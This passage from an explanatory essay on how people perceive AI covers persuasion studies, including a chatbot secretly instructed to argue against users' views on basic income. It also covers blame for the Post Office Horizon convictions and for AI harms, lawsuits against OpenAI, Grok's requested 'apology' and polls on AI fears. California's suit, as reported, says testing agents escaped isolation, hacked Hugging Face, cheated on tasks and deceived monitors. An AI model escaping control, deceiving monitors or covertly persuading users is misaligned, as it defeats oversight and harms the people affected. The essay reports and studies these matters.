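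The researchers then limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. It normally replied within a second and wrote about 294 words at a time, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

With the limits in place, participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7. They rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like, although it persuaded them less. This is evidence against the idea that machines persuade mainly by seeming human.

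In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, listening or the other person's values than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they no longer found a reliable difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the people.

Information therefore accounts for much, and perhaps nearly all, of the AI's advantage in these debates. Rapport's contribution is harder to determine because limiting the AI also reduced people's enjoyment and their sense of being understood, and either could have made them less receptive. To measure it, researchers would have to change the AI's warmth while keeping its claims the same, which neither of Hackenburg's studies did. The studies do suggest that rapport adds little on public policy, where people expect to hear facts.

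The AI also did well at persuading people to give to charity, which is a more emotional decision. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Its instructions were to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. But participants also rated it as more empathetic and emotionally engaging than the fundraisers, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the increase came from information and how much from feeling. Deciding to give may also have made participants rate the conversation more kindly.

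Being persuaded by information is reasonable if the information is true, but participants could hardly tell whether it was. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people suspected the persuader of making things up, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Although it happens in conversation, this error belongs to the picture of the computer as a logical machine, as does the misplaced confidence that long explanations inspire.

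Most of the effect also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's average influence on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Participants in these studies were paid to talk to a chatbot they had never used before. A familiar assistant might be more dangerous, because its user has come to trust it and may not notice when it is arguing for a position. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. Many had transferred their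 preferences from the assistant they normally used. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly over the four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

For the next eight weeks, the chatbot followed secret instructions to argue with some participants about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued against each person's view, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

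Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader scale of three questions, the hidden arguments had a small, just detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The main reason is that people seldom talk to chatbots about subjects related to basic income. The subject came up in only 3.4% of the conversations where the chatbot had instructions to raise it, and 40% of users of that chatbot never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. When it did come up, the relevant sentences had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received at least one hidden argument, the estimated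 effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's.

Trust in the chatbot did little to make up for this. The effect looked larger among people who had trusted it beforehand, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment does not cleanly test rapport, because the hidden arguments were rarer and shorter than the open ones. A company willing to argue more forcefully might have more influence, but at a greater risk of losing customers. Even with this restrained version, users were slightly more likely to feel the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it.

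The open conversation also shows that people can find a machine's arguments convincing without trusting its intentions or thinking that it cares about them. Many people who had it changed their minds, even though they rated the chatbot as far more biased, and far more obviously trying to persuade them, than people who had chatted about autumn did. Velez and colleagues had deliberately chosen an issue on which few Americans hold firm views, so an open argument about abortion might be much less persuasive.

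## Whom do people blame when a machine does harm?

Trusting a machine too much can harm the person who trusts it. When the machine harms someone else, people have to decide who was at fault, and their picture of the computer influences that decision. If they assume the machine was right, they look for the fault in the people near it. If they think it has a mind, they may blame the machine itself and possibly blame its makers less.

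### Missing money at the Post Office

Most British post offices are shops that sub-postmasters run on the Post Office's behalf, handling its cash. From the late 1990s, sub-postmasters had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If sub-postmasters counted less, the system showed a shortfall, and the Post Office usually expected them to repay it.

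If Horizon expected £30,000 and the safe held £26,000, somebody might have stolen £4,000, a clerk might have typed a wrong figure, or the software might have counted one payment twice. The screen showed the same shortfall in each case. The Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, used Horizon's figures as evidence of theft, fraud and false accounting. Honest people were especially at risk of being charged with false accounting, because a sub-postmaster who couldn't explain a shortfall sometimes declared that his accounts balanced so that he could open the next day. That declaration was false whether or not any money was missing.

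According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. That is a rise from about 8 a year to more than 50. The new software could have been detecting thefts that the old accounts had missed, or reporting losses that didn't exist. Someone who believes that computers never get their sums wrong will consider only the first explanation. Many sub-postmasters went to prison (Legal Cheek, *Legal presumption in spotlight*). In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions.

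The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. The term compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. The sub-postmasters were in this position because they had to answer for Horizon's totals but couldn't inspect its code or see whether other branches had the same trouble.

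### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. According to Computer Weekly, Section 69 of a 1984 Act had required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could rely on its records. The Post Office lobbied against this rule, which might make a prosecution fail on a technicality. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repeal. "The Post Office got its way," the Law Gazette wrote. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) paraphrases this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

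The presumption is sensible for routine evidence, since few trials would benefit from an engineer's testimony that a phone's clock was accurate. But it relies on defendants being able to find evidence of a fault if there is one. A sub-postmaster saw only the shortfalls in his own branch, so he had little evidence with which to rebut the presumption. Evidence of a software fault was more likely to be in the records of Fujitsu and the Post Office, and the Post Office was often prosecuting him.

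The government has partly defended the presumption. DIGIT reports that the government blames the injustices on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but a prosecutor who had to prove that a system works would at least have to look for its faults.

Post Office branches used another accounting program, Capture, in the 1990s, when the older rule, section 69, still required formal proof that the computer worked. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that convictions based on Capture were unsafe. If the group is right, section 69 did not protect those defendants.

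Reform has been slow. The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025 and allowed 12 weeks for replies. Later that year, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* described the presumption as still in force and called for urgent change. It also pointed to revelations that the courts service had covered up a software bug that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear. In January 2026, ministers committed to modernising disclosure, the process by which prosecutors share evidence with the defence, in an *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review*. Better disclosure would help a future sub-postmaster find the evidence he needs, but the burden of finding it would remain with him. The government does not seem to have announced a decision on the presumption itself.

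### Which kind of mind attracts blame?

Whether a machine has a mind matters more when it appears to make decisions than it did in the Horizon trials, where nobody had to ask. Gray and colleagues found that people's views on whether a character deserved punishment depended far more on its agency than on its capacity for experience. This makes sense, because blaming someone usually implies that they could have foreseen the harm and acted differently, which doesn't require the ability to feel pain. People credit machines with only modest moral agency, meaning responsibility for right and wrong. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, Tesla's self-driving software scored highest of the 14 AI systems, but its score was about the same as a chimpanzee's and below a corporation's.

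Agency explains why people blame an adult more than a mouse, but it explains less clearly why one person blames a chatbot and another doesn't. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo gave 180 people stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas. For each story, participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. A rating one point higher for the AI's experience, on a seven-point scale, went with about 4 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI, compared with only about 1 for agency.

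This is the opposite of what the earlier research would predict. But one of the two questions about experience asked whether the AI had a personality, which isn't quite a feeling, and people who credit a photo program with emotions may credit it with anything. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that neither agency nor experience predicted blame well. Among their American participants, the correlation with blame for an AI was 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, neither reliably different from zero. However, they had asked about the AI systems people used every day, not the ones in the stories.

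People can also blame a machine for failing to be logical. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, describe early work by Malle and others (2015) in which people blamed a robot more than a human for not making the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma. That choice usually means sacrificing one person to save several. Perhaps people forgave the human for hesitating to kill but expected the robot to save as many lives as possible.

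### A program that robs banks

Carro and Lagnado tested more directly how blame depends on a machine's freedom to choose. Their British and American participants read a story about a theft from bank accounts involving a user and an AI system, then rated how much the user and the system were each to blame, from 0 to 100. Versions of the story differed in which decisions the user made and which the system made.

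| Who made the decisions | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

People shifted blame to the AI when it chose the method. They shifted no more when it also chose the goal, even though the AI in that version was seeking power. When the AI only carried out a criminal's instructions, people still rated its blame near the middle of the scale.

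They still blamed the AI less than they would have blamed a person. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the banks. The human's blame score was 94, compared with 74 when the AI made the same decision.

If choosing matters this much, a writer might shift blame by describing a program as if it makes choices. Petersen and Almor tested this on 122 students at the University of South Carolina (*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, 2025). The students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" when it recommended the cure, based on what it "knew" about its users. In the other, it was a product that a company had designed, and it generated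 the recommendation from the company's data. In Dennett's terms, the first wording encourages an intentional stance and the second a design stance.

On average, the wording made almost no difference. Students rated the AI's responsibility at 49.9 out of 100 after the first version and 49.1 after the second. Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that the first wording shifted responsibility from the company to the AI, because they found these effects in statistical models that included each student's experience with AI. Their conclusion about the company looks weak, since its average rating was slightly higher with the first wording (72.1) than with the second (69.3). Both versions also mentioned that the patients' families were preparing to sue the company, which may have led students to hold it responsible.

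The students' experience with AI made a clearer difference. On average, the quarter with the least experience rated the AI's responsibility at 60, and the quarter with the most rated it at 34. Their ratings of the company were much closer, at 70 and 66. The three most common individual ratings for the AI were 0, 50 and 100, so some students thought a program could not be responsible at all and others held it fully responsible.

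A single person can also be inconsistent about whether a machine is responsible. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame* describes a study of drivers who consulted a smart assistant. Participants insisted that the assistant was only a tool, but still considered it partly responsible for how the drive turned out. They did not do this when the driver used an ordinary instrument. Whether the assistant communicated in words made no difference, so a machine can receive some of the blame without talking like a person.

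### Does the company get off more lightly?

People can blame a machine and still blame the company that made it, just as a parent can be angry with both a dog and its owner. The experiments' results differ, partly because they measure blame in different ways.

In two of Joo's three studies, participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility. In both, people who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. In one, Joo encouraged people to see a mind in the AI by calling it Tony and describing it as a fun-loving guy who played the guitar. Both results in that study passed a one-sided statistical test but would have failed the more usual two-sided one.

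The format itself can also produce this result. Suppose a woman thinks an AI deserves 2 points of blame and the company that made it deserves 6. As shares of 100%, these are 25% and 75%. If she then raises the AI's blame to 3 points and leaves the company's at 6, the shares become 33% and 67%. The company's share has fallen by 8 percentage points, although she blames it as much as before.

In Joo's other study, 163 participants could give each party as much or as little blame as they liked. They blamed an AI with a name, a dog and a favourite film more than an AI without these details. They did not blame the company, the programmers or the government any less, and the ratings for these parties rose slightly, though not reliably.

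Carro and Lagnado also used separate ratings, and their results suggest that people can add another culprit. When they included a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored the results, participants gave the developer a large part in causing the theft and still blamed the AI about as much as before. The user's ratings fell instead. They also fell when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user had only asked for money, her blame fell from 50 to 28, even though she had done nothing different.

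A company may be blamed less when its machine seems to have no mind. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments in which people judged a brand less harshly after an error by an algorithm than after an error by a human. They saw the algorithm as having less agency, and so held it less responsible. This is a strange reason to forgive the company, which chose to use the algorithm. Many people who see a computer as a logical machine apparently treat its mistakes more like bad luck, when they ought to look for whoever programmed or deployed it. Consumers were less forgiving when the algorithm seemed more human, so giving it a personality could also increase the blame for the company.

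Joo describes how an institution tried to blame an algorithm. In 2020 Stanford Medical Center gave early doses of the COVID-19 vaccine to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, while some administrators and people working from home were on the priority list. Its leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to a "very complex" algorithm. Protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also carried signs that read "We don't trust them".

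Many chatbot users also blame the company rather than the machine. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a small study of manipulative chatbot designs, 22 participants blamed the company for a chatbot that simulated authority, 8 blamed the model and 2 blamed the user. When the chatbot's reasoning was hidden, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Those who blamed the company thought it had built the chatbot to behave this way or allowed it to, probably for its own benefit, and some suspected it had done so deliberately.

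### When jurors can't blame the machine

Courts have to divide responsibility because somebody has to pay. In an American civil case, the jury may have to decide what percentage of the fault belongs to each party, including the victim. It cannot assign any fault to an AI system, which is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know what happens to the blame that jurors would otherwise give it.

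Researchers recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and showed each two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both cases, 36% blamed the AI in at least one. One juror gave 65% of the fault to a system that had deleted data "without checking with anyone first" and none to the company. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

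Three jurors had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript, but they reassigned the AI's 15% in very different ways.

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second juror's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

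The first juror treated the AI's fault as the company's. The second divided everyone else's share by 0.85, the fraction of the fault that had not been the AI's. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's. Under the common rule that reduces a victim's compensation by her share of the fault, someone who had lost $100,000 would receive $90,000 from the first juror and $75,000 from the third. In some states, a victim with any fault receives nothing.

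In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more blame than if the company had absorbed the AI's entire share. This standard is demanding because it counts even the second juror's neutral rescaling as a shift of blame. Compared with that rescaling, the victim or user gained extra blame in 27% of answers. The lower figure is safer, though some of it may reflect ordinary inconsistency, since no comparison group answered the same question twice.

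These jurors could therefore begin by blaming the machine and end by blaming its victim, because they could not hold a machine to account. Courts also blamed sub-postmasters, but because they presumed that the machine was right. Both times, the people nearest the machine were available to take the blame.

Lawmakers can prevent some of this by deciding in advance who pays. Nguyen and colleagues note that the European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so an injured person won't have to prove the maker was careless. By contrast, in 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

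### Suing the developer

The attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also held the company responsible, rather than its software, when they filed separate suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT on 14 October 2026. They allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. They want court orders to change how ChatGPT operates, as well as penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

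In these suits, the states say OpenAI deliberately encouraged people to see ChatGPT as a caring partner by designing it to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, so that people would trust it and use it more. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of harming children through a product that was "pretending to be their fake friend". On this theory, a teenager who believed the chatbot cared about him was not being foolish, because the company had built it to give him that impression.

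OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after AI agents the company was testing escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 of them publicly. The state's demands include an end to the alleged practices,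 the surrender of any profits from them and $2,500 for each proven violation of its unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI took the matter seriously and had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. He did not suggest that the agents, rather than the company, were to blame. No court has yet ruled on the allegations in any of these suits.

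California's complaint also shows that people can easily believe a machine has agency and still blame its maker. The complaint describes models that "cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Such an accusation would count against a human employee, but here it counts against the company, because the more capable of deceit a system seems, the more reckless it is to run it without safeguards. Carro and Lagnado's participants reasoned similarly when the developer had ignored its own test results. They thought the developer was better able to foresee the theft than the user who had ordered it.

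However, the suits are not evidence that the public thinks this way, because the states could not have sued ChatGPT itself even if every voter blamed it. A claim that a company misled its customers is also about what the company said and did.

### An apology that nobody made

Journalists are freer than courts to treat a machine as responsible. On 28 December 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced a sexualized image of two young girls at a user's request. A statement then appeared on Grok's social media account that began "I deeply regret an incident" and said that the image might have broken American law. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) explained that Grok, not xAI, had written the statement after a user asked it for an apology, and that the company had said nothing for days.

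Many newsrooms still reported it as an apology. User Mag's *Is anyone going to take accountability* collected examples, including local CBS headlines that read "Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologized" and a Reuters headline that began "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images". According to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice*, several outlets also reported that Grok was "fixing" the safeguards, which a chatbot answering posts could not do.

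Grok could just as easily produce the opposite statement. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* (Orland, 2026) quotes another post from the same account that dismissed the complaints with "It's just pixels". The two posts appeared within 24 hours of each other. If a spokesman had made both statements, reporters would have asked which one the company stood by.

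Someone who apologizes to an injured person usually accepts responsibility and promises to behave differently. Grok's text was worded like an apology, but the chatbot had nothing to lose by admitting fault. The text also included the claim that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Anyone who reported this as an official statement treated text that a user had requested as a commitment by the company.

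The company's own response came on 3 January from the safety team at X, the social network where Grok posts. The team blamed the users who had asked for the images and warned that they could lose their accounts or face legal consequences. It did not apologise for what Grok could do, as Ars Technica reported in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

The headlines do not prove that readers blamed Grok. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* used the same language in its headline, but its text reported that social media users doubted the apology and blamed Musk and xAI's developers.

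## How does the picture people hold shape what they fear?

People fear a machine for what they think it can do. Someone who sees a computer as a calculator can easily imagine it taking over a payroll clerk's work, or turning down a loan without letting the applicant explain, but has little reason to fear its flattery. Someone who sees it as a conversational partner may worry that it will manipulate her, or that she will grow so attached to it that she stops calling her friends. She is less likely to worry that it will get the dosage of a medicine wrong.

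The fear of losing control fits neither picture well. A computer that does only what it is told can't rebel, and a sympathetic companion wouldn't want to. Yet the fear is as old as the word "robot", which Pauketat and colleagues trace to a play about robots that rebel against humanity. It also troubled many of the Australians Morrison surveyed in 1981. The fear depends on imagining a machine with its own goals, whether or not it has feelings.

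### An assistant called Corion

In fiction, machines that act for themselves usually have feelings too, so it is hard to tell which quality frightens people. Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate the two, defining autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel.

The research began with three pilot studies of 374 Americans on Prolific. In one, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience. They associated autonomy with independence, decisions and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. Another 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. Their idea of autonomy was close to the scholarly one, but their idea of sentience mixed emotions with self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will, which they had also counted as part of autonomy. The last 150 people tried out descriptions for the main experiments.

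In those experiments, 2,702 people read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze entered the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing maths. In the version without autonomy, it stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient one felt nothing. Everyone then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Participants rated Corion's mind, then answered questions about AI in general, such as whether it deserves respect, whether it may harm future generations and whether they would support bans on advanced forms of it.

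One experiment varied only autonomy, and another varied only sentience. Each quality made AI seem about half a point more harmful on a seven-point scale (0.28 standard deviations for autonomy and 0.32 for sentience). Only sentience raised support for bans. Taken alone, these experiments would suggest that people fear sentient AI at least as much as autonomous AI.

But participants also assumed things about Corion that they hadn't been told. Those who read that it had feelings rated it much more autonomous (by 1.64 standard deviations) than those who read that it had none, and those who read that it was autonomous rated it more sentient (by 1.30). Either fear could therefore have come from the quality participants assumed rather than the one they read about.

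Pauketat and colleagues then ran two experiments in which each participant learned whether Corion had autonomy and whether it had sentience, which made four combinations. One group, for example, read that Corion enjoyed the breeze but could not turn itself on. In the larger experiment, the researchers removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" in case people found it odd that a sentient thing was not autonomous. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and "none" means an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

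| What people learned about | People | Autonomy's effect on perceived harm | Sentience's effect on perceived harm | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | 254 | 0.28 | – | None |
| Sentience only | 256 | – | 0.32 | Sentience raised it by 0.30 |
| Both, with labels | 741 | About 0.24 | None | Sentience lowered it by about 0.15 |
| Both, without labels | 1,451 | About 0.11 | None | None |

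When people knew about both sentience and autonomy, only autonomy made AI seem more harmful. The sentient Corion had probably alarmed people earlier because they assumed it could act for itself, and an exploratory analysis of the largest experiment supports this. Pauketat and colleagues ran the later experiments after ChatGPT's release, so they also considered whether the news had affected the results. That might explain why the effect of sentience disappeared, but less easily why the effect of autonomy remained.

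The result for bans did not replicate. Sentience raised support for them in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no difference in the largest. Support for a ban also does not necessarily reflect fear, because someone might want to ban sentient machines to spare them from suffering.

Even autonomy had only a small effect on fear, which was barely statistically significant in the largest experiment. In that experiment, the average person who read about an autonomous Corion saw more harm in AI than about 54% of those who read about a dependent one, compared with 50% if autonomy had made no difference. The small effect isn't surprising, since reading about an imaginary assistant interested in wind gives people little reason to fear for future generations.

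In the two experiments that described both sentience and autonomy, sentience increased the mind people saw in Corion about three times as much as autonomy did, and it did somewhat more to persuade them that AI deserves respect and fair treatment. When Pauketat and colleagues pooled all 42 effects from the four experiments, sentience had an average effect of 0.90 standard deviations and autonomy 0.70. These averages combine seven different measures, so they can't show which quality people fear more. The conclusion about fear depends on the two experiments that described both qualities.

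People who see a chatbot as a partner with feelings don't necessarily fear it. But many seem to assume that anything with feelings can also make its own decisions, and this assumption may make them more fearful.

### A friendly adviser and a risky investment

In Reani and colleagues' experiment with a financial adviser program, novices who found the adviser more human-like had more faith in its competence, and so saw less risk in following its recommendation. Liking the adviser did not explain why they saw less risk.

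The researchers built eight versions of the adviser program. Each showed either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, had either the name David or a bot name with a number, and wrote in either a chatty or a procedural style. Writing style had the largest effect on how human the adviser seemed, but it added only 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20, and the name made no difference. None of the designs reliably changed how much people trusted the adviser, so the results depend on how human each participant happened to find it.

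For each extra point of trust in the financial adviser's competence, people saw about a third of a point less risk in its recommendation. Trust in its concern for them was associated with slightly more perceived risk in one analysis and made no reliable difference in another. According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of trust lower perceived risk, but the results support this only for trust in competence.

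Human-likeness was also associated with a greater sense of risk that trust did not account for. Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, each extra point of human-likeness was directly associated with 0.16 points more perceived risk, and with only 0.06 points less through trust in competence. Among those who said they knew little, the direct increase was not distinguishable from zero, and the reduction through trust was 0.09 points. Reani and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may take an emotional tone as a sign of salesmanship or weak analysis.

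These effects are small, and everything the researchers measured explained only about 7% of the differences in perceived risk. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the "experts" may simply have been confident. The study recorded how risky the investment seemed, so it can't show whether novices or experts judged it better.

### Jobs, control and survival

In the 1950s office workers feared that electronic brains would take their jobs, and most Americans now expect AI to reduce employment. Gallup (2026) found that 79% thought it would cut the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports a rise from 64% to 71% in the share who expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In the same June survey, 55% of adults under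 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time Pew had found a majority in that age group (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Far fewer people expect to lose their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The two findings are compatible. If one job in ten disappeared, the 79% who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the workers who weren't worried about their own.

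People can fear losing work to a machine without believing it has a mind. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, who pictured "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" running up and down the interstate. To replace him, a truck would only have to follow instructions without getting tired, as in the logical-machine picture.

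Larger fears are common too. In the same poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 38% were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of this combined 73% may be concerned about a catastrophe they think is unlikely. In the AIMS survey, which used stronger wording, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that 48% of Americans agreed in 2023 that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

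Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater worry for 52% of respondents, and agents for 33%. The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue agents, yet most people still seemed to think of AI mainly as a dangerous tool that people use. Because the question forced a choice, the 33% excludes anyone who feared autonomous AI but feared human misuse more. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

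When people think of AI, few seem to picture robots from films. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in February to name the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29% mentioned chatbots while only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. The question wasn't about danger, so some people may think of ChatGPT first and still fear something else.

The AIMS survey shows that fear can grow without more people believing that machines feel. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and, according to Pauketat and colleagues, to 66% in late 2024. The share who thought sentient AI already existed hardly changed. This fits the two Corion experiments that described both qualities, in which sentience did not make AI seem more harmful. But Anthis and colleagues found that Americans credited AI with more mental capacities overall in 2023 than in 2021, so some of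 the added worry may come from believing that machines have become smarter.

The Corion experiments used Prolific, so they probably drew on a less fearful group than the public. In the survey's late 2024 wave, Prolific users scored 4.47 on the seven-point index of perceived threat, compared with 4.72 for the sample matched to the census, and 57% of them supported the ban. This affects how frightened people were to begin with more than the comparison between autonomy and sentience.

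### The machine or its owners?

If self-driving trucks replaced Theusch, a haulage company would have decided to buy them and another company would have built them, so he might fear the machines, their owners or both. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of Americans thought AI companies wanted to replace workers, and the same share thought the companies wanted to gain power. Two thirds doubted that government policy would make sure people used AI appropriately. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

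Some of the worry about AI depends on who runs the government. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, Republicans were the more confident party, although overall confidence had barely moved. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, had replaced Joe Biden as president. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The two parties seem unlikely to have swapped their ideas of what a computer is in under two years, so distrust of the government is a better explanation for the reversal.

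Disliking the president can't fully explain these fears, because majorities in both parties want the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes an analysis of AIMS data in which support for regulation depended on how dangerous people thought AI was and on their trust in the government, the AI industry and AI systems. People evidently distinguish, to some extent, between distrusting a machine and distrusting a company.

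Using AI doesn't seem to remove the worry. Neisser had expected the public's anxiety about computers to pass as the machines became familiar. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans. The share who were angry about AI had risen from 19% to 30% since late 2024. Neisser was writing about anxiety over unfamiliar machines, and familiarity may not help someone who worries about her employer.

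People may overlook the risk to their privacy whichever picture they hold. Someone who sees a chatbot as an unfeeling machine may confide in it because they think a machine can't gossip, and someone who sees it as a friend may trust it to keep a secret. Both may forget that a company stores the conversation. But people do worry about privacy when pollsters ask about it directly. Balara (2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI mostly hurt privacy and 13% said it helped. Voters were less negative about AI's effect on jobs.

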